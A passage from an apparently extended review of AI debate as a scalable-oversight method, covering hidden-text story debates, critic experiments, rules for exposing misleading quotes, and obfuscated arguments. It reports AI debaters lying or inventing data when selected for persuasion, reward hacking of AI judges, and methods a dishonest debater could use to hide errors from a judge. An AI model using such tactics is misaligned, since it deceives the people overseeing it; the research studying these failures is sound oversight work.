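In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) again used hidden stories from QuALITY, with Qwen 2.5 models of three sizes. They improved the debaters' instructions without changing the models. They began with 35 instructions in seven families, including rational argument, authority, emotional appeal and deception. In each of twenty generations, they tested the instructions against each other in debates, dropped the worse half of each family, and had a model write new variants of the rest.

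One version of the experiment kept instructions that won debates, and the other kept pairs of instructions that led the judge to the right answer. In 83% of the combinations of model size and number of questions, the instructions selected for winning lost less accuracy on new questions, and they often matched or beat the others on those questions. This is encouraging because a developer can select for winning without knowing any right answers. But some of the training sets had only three, five or ten questions, and instructions selected for accuracy can easily overfit to so few stories. With 100 questions, the medium-sized model did slightly better with instructions selected for accuracy.

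One run also gives a reason for caution, because deceptive strategies overtook rational ones in the last two of its twenty generations, after rational ones had led for most of the run. The original instructions for the deceptive strategies told the debater to lie, invent data or manipulate. Reedi and colleagues conclude that developers should not select for persuasion alone. Two generations of one run with the smallest model are little evidence of a trend, but a longer run could have shown whether the deceptive strategies stayed ahead.

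#### When the judge can see everything

In several studies from 2026, nothing was hidden from the judge, and the results help explain why hidden texts are such a favourable case. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a model solve a programming or logic problem and defend its solution. Another copy of the model, the critic, then said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model saw the problem, the solution and the arguments, and judged whether the solution was right. For comparison, the judge also worked without the critic. The table shows how much the critic changed the judge's F1, averaged over right and wrong solutions.

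| Debater and critic | Judge | Task | Change with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points |

The first three changes are statistically significant and the last two are not. With simpler instructions, the gain for the larger Qwen pair was only 7.3 points. Unlike the advisers in most earlier experiments, the models here defended answers they had reached themselves, so debate was compared with a stronger alternative.

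Elasky and colleagues found that the critic helped when two conditions held. The critic had to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge had to check the critic's claims instead of summarising them. Both conditions held for the first three pairs and neither held for the last two, so the experiment cannot show which matters more. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, their rewritten account from June 2026, adds mathematics problems and describes the pattern as a threshold of judge ability above which debate helps. Five pairs are too few to decide between these descriptions.

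A hidden-text debate largely meets both conditions by design. The debaters know more than the judge because they have read the story, and a program has already checked the quotes. This could explain why fairly weak judges benefit from debates about stories but not from debates about logic. As in the experiments by Arnesen and colleagues, replies did not measurably help, and a single independent critique gave almost all of the benefit.

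Carro and colleagues found that human judges improved after reading debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5, but results with model judges were mixed. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that fall could be due to chance (p = 0.068). Both models were right about 85% of the time before the debate, so persuasive false arguments could turn more of their correct answers into wrong ones than they could for a judge who starts at 50%.

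Weak judges may do better if the two sides cooperate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two models work through their disagreements step by step instead of competing. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the two models, the weakest judge did 6.3% better than with debate, but two stronger judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. Apparently, the stronger judges could learn from the conflict, while the weakest found an agreed account easier to check.

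*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) applied debate training to mathematics rather than stories. The debate-trained models exploited the judge's mistakes less than models trained in the usual way on an AI judge's ratings, but their accuracy levelled off below that of models trained with the right answers. They learned to point out errors much more easily than to persuade the judge of the true solution after an opponent had presented a flawed one. The researchers still expect that "hacking the judge is the default outcome" of debate training with current models, unless developers restrict what the debaters can do.

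## Which rules make a misleading quote easier to expose?

The most promising rules let an opponent explain what is wrong with a quote, add the words it leaves out, or demand a better one. But a dishonest debater can often use the same rules to cast doubt on a good quote. Researchers have tested few of these rules separately, and some exist only as proposals.

### Rebuttals that make claims

A rebuttal quote works when a sentence in the text contradicts the claim. It cannot be used to show a gap, because the opponent can only copy sentences that exist. In the claim about the film banned in China, for example, the opponent cannot quote the missing link between politics and the reviewer's excitement.

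Ought proposed that each rebuttal should instead be a claim with its own supporting quotes and rebuttal, but never tested this. An opponent of the claim about the banned film could have written that none of the subclaims shows the reviewer was glad about the politics, and then quoted the praise for the film's art. The other side could have answered by quoting a line welcoming the spread of the film's politics. If they didn't, the judge would have some reason to think the review contained no such line.

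Ought suggested letting rebuttals make claims because judges overlooked missing evidence and some wording was ambiguous or figurative. Each of the nine false claims that Ought counted as accepted had at least one of these problems, so the rule might have helped with all nine. But eight of the nine also had steps that were too complex, and a rebuttal with its own quotes and counter-rebuttal gives a judge more to think about.

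If every step had one rebuttal claim and separate judges evaluated it, the average depth-2 tree would also need about 63 judgments instead of 32. A single persuasive but false rebuttal could defeat a true claim, because a claim tree fails if any step fails. Free argument could also distract the judge, as it did when GPT-4-Turbo judged debates about stories.

Barnes and Christiano describe a related rule in *Debate update*, an account of debates between people about physics problems. The debaters break each answer into smaller claims and continue the debate about only one of them. A dishonest debater could make claims that were all true but together suggested something false, which left the opponent with no false claim to pick. They therefore added a question to every round about which answer is better, given everything the debaters have stated in that round. An opponent who accepts every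 claim can choose this question and argue that the claims don't support the conclusion, as the rebuttal to the banned film claim needed to do. Barnes and Christiano introduced the rule because of problems in their experiments, but did not report how much it improved judges' accuracy.

### Longer quotes and surrounding lines

Showing more of the text helps when a short quote leaves out who is speaking, cuts off a qualification, or contains a "this" that refers to the previous sentence. The simplest way to show more is to raise the quote limit. In pilot debates, Michael and colleagues found that debaters did not always use longer limits, while shorter ones sometimes made it hard to present a complete argument. They chose a limit of 250 quoted characters per turn for practical reasons, and did not measure whether a higher limit would have exposed more misleading quotes.

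A higher limit also helps only if the debater uses it well. A debater who wants a character's lie to look like a fact can use the extra length to quote another part of the story. Software could instead show the judge the lines around every quote. The judge would then have seen that Al Gore was describing the tobacco industry's view, and that Jacques Chirac was talking about one evening's vote.

The extra reading would be modest for a short story. Judges of the human debates in 2023 saw 3.5% of the story on average, or about 970 characters. If software had added text as long as the quote on each side of it, they would have seen at most 10.5%, or about 2,900 characters. The added text would slow judges down and give debaters more irrelevant details to argue about. It also wouldn't include evidence several pages away.

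No experiment has isolated the effect of letting judges see the lines around a quote. In 2022, judges could click on a quote to see it in the story, but everyone who saw quotes had this option, so there was no comparison group. In 2023, judges learned to ask for particular quotes to be expanded, and found this useful with dishonest consultants. The judges' screen also listed quotes in the order they appear in the story. That could help a judge notice that a line about a character's plans comes from the beginning and so may not describe what she ends up doing.

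### The right to complete a quote

American courts let the opposing side supply missing context. Under Rule 106, printed in the House Judiciary Committee's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2025), when one side introduces all or part of a statement, the other can insist that the court also hear the rest of it, or a separate statement, if fairness requires considering them together. According to the drafters' original note, reproduced in Justia's *2012 US Code* (2012), the rule exists because material taken out of context can mislead, and a correction later in the trial may come too late to repair the damage.

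An amendment that took effect on 1 December 2023 strengthened the rule. *Evidence* (Capra, Saltzburg and Arguello, 2023) reprints the official explanation, which uses the example of a murder suspect who admits having owned the weapon but adds that he sold it months before the killing. If prosecutors introduce only the admission, jurors will take him to mean that he owned it at the time of the crime. Some courts had let prosecutors keep out the rest as hearsay, which is a statement made outside court and offered as proof of what it asserts. The amendment removed this objection and extended the rule from written and recorded statements to all statements, including unrecorded conversations.

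This right applies only when the first part created a false impression of the statement and the added part corrects it. Evidence that merely contradicts the other side does not qualify. For example, a suspect who first denies a crime and later confesses cannot introduce the denial just because prosecutors introduced the confession. Without this limit, either side could use a short quote as an excuse to introduce much more material.

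A right of completion could also work in hidden-text debates, but this is untested. In the debates run by Michael and colleagues, an opponent could quote the rest of a passage only by using some of their own 250 characters. A separate allowance would let them complete the quote without using up those characters. The judge would also have to see the completed quote before reaching a verdict, since some judges stopped after the opening statements, before either debater could respond.

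Deciding what fairness requires is difficult because the judge of a hidden-text debate, unlike a court, cannot read the whole text before ruling. A neutral person or model with the text could rule instead, but researchers would have to trust that person or model. Without a ruling, a dishonest debater could bury an honest quote in irrelevant sentences. A small fixed allowance for added sentences would limit this abuse, but would also exclude some of the context that an honest debater needs.

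American high-school debate tournaments forbid distortion, which means adding or deleting words so that the evidence no longer supports its author's conclusion. They also forbid clipping, which means claiming to have read out a passage while skipping parts of it. Opponents may ask to see the source, and a debater who breaks these rules can lose the round. String matching already catches added words and unmarked cuts within a quote. It does not catch a quote that stops just before an important qualification, so the threat of a penalty would help only if someone could compare the quote with the full text.

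### Rewriting a quote so that it stands alone

Another way to supply context is to put it into the sentence. Choi and colleagues (2021) called this decontextualization, in which a person or model rewrites a sentence so that it keeps its meaning but makes sense without the surrounding text. Fact-checking systems have since used models to rewrite claims in a similar way before looking for evidence.

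Blote's line about the building in the flying-carrier story shows how this works:

- **Original quote:** "this must be the assembly area"
- **Rewritten version:** Blote said that the place where Dan had taken him must be the assembly area.

The new version identifies the speaker and explains "this". A judge can now see that the line is the opinion of a character, Blote, who might be wrong. But a program that searches the story for the new sentence will not find it. The longest part it can match is "must be the assembly area", so it would have to mark the rewritten quote as unverified.

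Brackets are a partial solution, though they are untested in hidden-text debates. A debater could write "[Blote:] this [place] must be the assembly area", and the program could ignore the words in brackets and match the rest against the story. The judge would know which words came from the story and which the debater had added. But the program would also accept "this [factory] must be the assembly area", even though the debate is about whether the place is a factory or a prison. Someone must still check the words in brackets, and an opponent can do so only if the rules allow a reply.

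Rewriting a quote works best for details that nobody disputes, such as the speaker's name. When people dispute what the quote means, the rewriter has to settle that first. For example, a rewriter can't put an ironic sentence into literal words and keep its meaning without deciding that it is ironic.

### Questions, turn order and extra rounds

Questions from the judge can bring out evidence that a debater left out. Michael and colleagues also let judges tell the debaters what they needed to prove. In feedback sessions, judges concluded that it often helped to describe a scenario in which the answer the consultant opposed was right, and ask the consultant to disprove it. They also recommended asking for evidence against that answer, because a consultant asked for evidence in its favour can reply that there is none. The judges drew these lessons from experience, without a controlled test. Khan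 and colleagues tested questions from human judges and found that they did not improve accuracy.

The order of turns may also matter. Michael and colleagues had both sides write their opening statements at the same time so that a dishonest debater could not adapt a false story to the honest one. The debaters took later turns in sequence to make the argument easier to follow. The judge saw each pair of speeches only after both were finished, because dishonest debaters tended to take longer and the delay could reveal who they were. The researchers chose these rules after pilots and did not compare judges' accuracy under different orders.

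They also suggested requiring another round whenever the judge has seen only one round or has just changed sides, so that the judge can't accept a new argument and end the debate before anyone can answer it. Michael and colleagues have not tested this rule, but their results put an upper limit on its benefit. About six of the 24 wrong verdicts in human debates came after a single round, and two more came immediately after the judge changed sides. Correcting all eight would have raised accuracy from 84% to about 90%. The true benefit would probably be smaller, because an extra round also gives a dishonest debater another chance to change a correct verdict.

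Barnes and Christiano used cross-examination against a different trick, in which a dishonest debater makes an ambiguous statement early on and later chooses whichever meaning is most convenient. If the debater is a model, software can save a copy of it when it makes the statement. The opponent can later ask that copy what it meant, without revealing how the debate has developed, and quote its answer to the judge. The debater must therefore commit to a meaning in advance or risk contradicting itself.

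In the human debates, debaters could not be copied partway through, so a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate answered for them. Another option was to let the opponent go back and change earlier choices if an answer was unexpected. Both methods take extra time, and a debater can abuse the second by repeatedly asking to go back.

### Does it matter which quote an opponent answers?

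When debaters can show only part of the evidence, the best reply may depend on the argument it answers. *Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2001) shows this with a simple model. Five pieces of evidence each support one of two answers. They are independent and equally important, so the right answer is the one that at least three pieces support. Two debaters know all five pieces, but each can show only those that support their own side. They cannot fake evidence, and the judge has time for only two pieces in total.

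With five pieces there are 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations. Glazer and Rubinstein counted how many lead to the wrong answer under different rules:

| Rule | Combinations judged wrongly |
|---|---|
| One debater wins by showing any two pieces | 10 |
| Both debaters show one piece at the same time, under the best rule | 5 |
| One debater wins by showing two pieces from the same group, either 1, 2 and 3 or 4 and 5 | 4 |
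| One debater shows a piece and the other answers it, under the best rule | 3 |

The figure for simultaneous turns counts ten combinations as half a mistake each, because the result is effectively a coin toss. Of these rules, the best has the second debater answer the first:

| First debater shows | Second debater wins only by showing |
|---|---|
| Piece 1 | Piece 2 |
| Piece 2 | Piece 3 or 5 |
| Piece 3 | Piece 4 |
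| Piece 4 | Piece 2 or 5 |
| Piece 5 | Piece 1 or 4 |

Piece 3 cannot answer piece 1, even though both are equally strong, because the judge also learns from what the second debater does not show. A second debater who could show piece 2 would do so and win, so a different answer reveals that piece 2 supports the first debater. Suppose a second debater without a winning answer shows the lowest-numbered piece that supports them. If they answer piece 1 with piece 3, the judge knows that pieces 1 and 2 support the first debater and piece 3 supports the second. The first debater is right unless pieces 4 and 5 both support the second, so the probability that the first debater is right is 75%. If the answer is piece 4, piece 3 must also support the first debater, who is then certainly right.

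People seem to have a similar intuition. Glazer and Rubinstein asked students in Tel Aviv to imagine debating whether education had improved in most of the world's capitals. An opponent had shown that education had got worse in Bangkok, and the students could reply with evidence of improvement in Manila, Cairo, Brussels or Mexico City. Half of the 38 students chose Manila, the closest city, although all four were equally relevant. When the opponent's example was Amsterdam, 78% of another group of 62 chose Brussels. These surveys measured which reply people found most persuasive, not whether such replies lead to better decisions.

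Following that intuition can even make decisions worse. Requiring an opponent to answer a Far Eastern city with another Far Eastern city, and any other city with one outside the region, leads to seven mistakes. That is more than twice as many as under the best rule, and more than the four made when one debater shows two cities from the same group.

For quotes, the model suggests that a judge should notice when an opponent ignores the obvious place to look for a rebuttal. If a debater quotes half of a conversation and the opponent replies with a quote from a different chapter, the rest of the conversation may support the debater. This application is untested, and it depends on the opponent being skilled enough to find the best reply. It also assumes that each piece of evidence clearly supports one side, but debaters often quote the same line to support opposite answers.

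Glazer and Rubinstein also describe a procedure that makes no mistakes. One debater names three pieces of evidence that they claim support their answer, without showing them, and the other wins only by showing that one of the three does not. A debater who has three supporting pieces can name them safely, but one who has fewer must include a piece that doesn't support their answer, which the opponent can expose. This supports letting debaters make claims that go beyond their quotes, as long as the opponent can refute a false claim with a single piece of evidence. A single piece may not be enough when the dispute is about a gap in a review or an insult that sounds like a description of someone's age.

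### When the judge can check a few facts

A 2026 experiment found that letting a debate judge check the text directly a few times could make the judge's decisions worse. The experimenter had Claude Opus 4.6 write three page-long descriptions of invented continents and 106 questions about them that required combining several facts. For example, one question was whether a blockade had ultimately strengthened or weakened a country's economy.

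Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, which could both read the description, argued for opposing answers over three rounds. The judge was either the same model or the much smaller Llama 3 8B. It could not see the description, but it could ask a separate copy of the larger model whether the text supported statements from the debate. This checker was supposed to answer "yes", "no" or "not addressed".

| Questions allowed | Wrong verdicts, larger judge | Wrong verdicts, smaller judge |
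|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | not tested |

The experimenter examined cases in which the judge was right without checks and wrong with them. About 60% of the larger judge's new mistakes happened because the checker wrongly rejected something the honest debater had said. In one case, the judge asked whether the text stated that a penalty had been paid "without dispute". The text mentioned the payment but not whether anyone disputed it, so the checker should have answered "not addressed". Instead it answered "no", which made the honest debater appear to be lying.

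About 80% of the smaller judge's new mistakes came from a different error. The judge asked about something true but irrelevant that the dishonest debater had said, received a "yes", and concluded that the dishonest debater's whole argument was better. Verified quotes carry the same risk, because a judge may treat a tag that confirms a quote's wording as if it confirmed the debater's conclusion.

The results do not show that all checking is harmful. The last row of the table covers only 39 debates, while every other row covers 318. At the error rate without checks, a judge would have about a 47% chance of making no mistakes in 39 debates, so the perfect score is weak evidence that many checks help. The larger judge was also right 98% of the time without checks, which left little for a checker to improve. String matching would not have made the checker's error about the penalty, because it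 compares words without interpreting them, although it can wrongly reject a quote over a small copying error.

A better checker should reduce the larger judge's errors, but the smaller judge also needs to ask better questions. Before asking whether a fact is true, a judge could ask whether it would change the verdict. The experimenter suggested improving the checker and letting judges question the debaters, but had no computing budget left to test either idea.

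### Obfuscated arguments

Even with unlimited rounds, an honest debater may know that a conclusion is false without being able to find the mistake in the argument for it. Barnes and Christiano call this the problem of obfuscated arguments. In the prime-counting example, an opponent can always pick out a false part, but that works only if the opponent can calculate which part is false.

For example, cryptographers use a test to show that the number RSA-2048 has prime factors, without finding them. A dishonest debater who denies this could choose a number X in the middle of the possible range and claim both that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and that it has none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false, but can't tell which without knowing more about the factors. Barnes and Christiano use this trick to illustrate a more general method, but doubt that the trick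 itself would work in a debate, since a judge might realise that finding factors is much harder than running the test.

To defend a false claim F, the dishonest debater picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and makes two claims:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of these claims is false. If A is true, the error is in claim 2, because F is false. If A is false, the error is in claim 1. An honest debater who doesn't know whether A is true cannot tell which claim is false. The dishonest debater can then defend each claim in the same way, so that there are four claims and still only one error. After ten rounds of splitting, there are 1,024 claims, and a judge who checks one at random has less than a 0.1% chance of finding the error.

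The judge can't reject arguments just for being long, because honest ones can be long too. Barnes and Christiano give two honest physics arguments that had 20 to 30 parts before the debaters had finished expanding them. In one, the largest disagreement about any final part was whether it was about 100% or 96% likely to be true. A judge would often have had to be at least 99% sure of a part to side with the honest debater. A dishonest opponent can also claim that a correct argument must contain a mistake somewhere.

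Barnes and Christiano found such arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, and none of their rules solved the problem. Cross-examination can stop a debater from changing what a claim means, but not from making a claim that neither side knows to be true or false. Honest experts may also reach their answers through experience that they can't break down into steps for a judge, much as Barnes's debaters could not explain how they recognised subtext.

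In the discussion below the report, a reader proposed that both debaters write out their full arguments beforehand and quote from each other's. An honest debater could then point to an unsupported passage and demand the sentences that support it. Some gaps would be easier to expose because each debater could search the opponent's whole argument. The reply was that debate might work much like this in practice, but only for arguments short enough to write down. Prover-estimator debate is a more recent theoretical attempt to deal with longer arguments. In it, the opponent gives each part of the argument a probability instead of naming the false part.

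#### Do quotes avoid the problem?

Michael and colleagues did not find obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem in their debates about stories. Only 4% of the wrong verdicts in human debates, about one debate, involved an exchange that even an attentive judge would have found hard to follow. Quotes may be one reason, because if a dishonest debater invents an event, the opponent can search the story for it and the judge can demand the line that describes it. In a short story, debaters can also make few factual claims whose truth neither of them knows.

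But the debates differed from the physics experiments in other ways. The judges could ask questions, and the debaters wrote freely instead of splitting their arguments into a formal tree. Michael and colleagues also acknowledge that stronger debaters might discover dishonest strategies that theirs did not. The result is encouraging for short texts, but it doesn't show that quotes prevented the problem.

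Quotes would help less if the dispute were about what they mean. A debater could build a long argument from genuine lines, with each step depending on a slightly doubtful judgment about a character's motives. String matching would confirm that every line is genuine but would not detect the error. Such an argument would be easier to make about a longer text, because there might not be time to check whether each interpretation fits the rest of it.

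### Would these rules have exposed "kids" and "brats"?

The false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The reviewer was mocking adults, and mentioned elsewhere that one was a college graduate. No experiment has tested these rules on this claim, so the table gives only their likely effects.

| Rule | Evidence for the rule | Likely effect on this claim |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuttal that makes a claim | Proposed, not tested | Could expose it, by explaining that "kids" is an insult and quoting the remark about the graduate |
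| Longer quotes or surrounding lines | Used, but not tested separately | Uncertain, because evidence of the activists' ages is scattered through the review |
| Right to complete a quote | Used in courts, not tested in hidden-text debates | Could add the remark about the graduate, but not show how old the others are |
| Rewriting | Not tested in hidden-text debates | Would not settle it, because the rewriter must first decide what "kids" means |
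| Questions from the judge | Mixed results | Could expose it, if the judge asks for a line that mentions high school |
| Cross-examination | Used in physics debates, effect not measured | Could make the debater commit to saying that the activists are teenagers |
| Extra round after the judge changes sides | Proposed, not tested | Would help only if the opponent used it to explain the quotes |
| Judging a reply by the quote it answers | Mathematical model only | Could backfire if the judge expects a rebuttal from the same part of the review |
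| Checking facts directly | Limited checking made some judges worse | Depends on what the judge asks |

A judge with one check could easily waste it. If the judge asked whether the reviewer calls the activists "kids", the checker would say yes, and the false claim would look stronger. It would be better to ask whether the review places them in high school. A reliable checker would not answer yes, and the judge would see that the quotes had never established the main point.

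The judge could get much the same information without a checker by asking the debater for a line about a school. A debater who had read the whole review and found such a line would have had a strong reason to quote it already. If the debater only repeats "kids" and "brats", the judge should become less confident in the claim, even before the opponent mentions the graduate.
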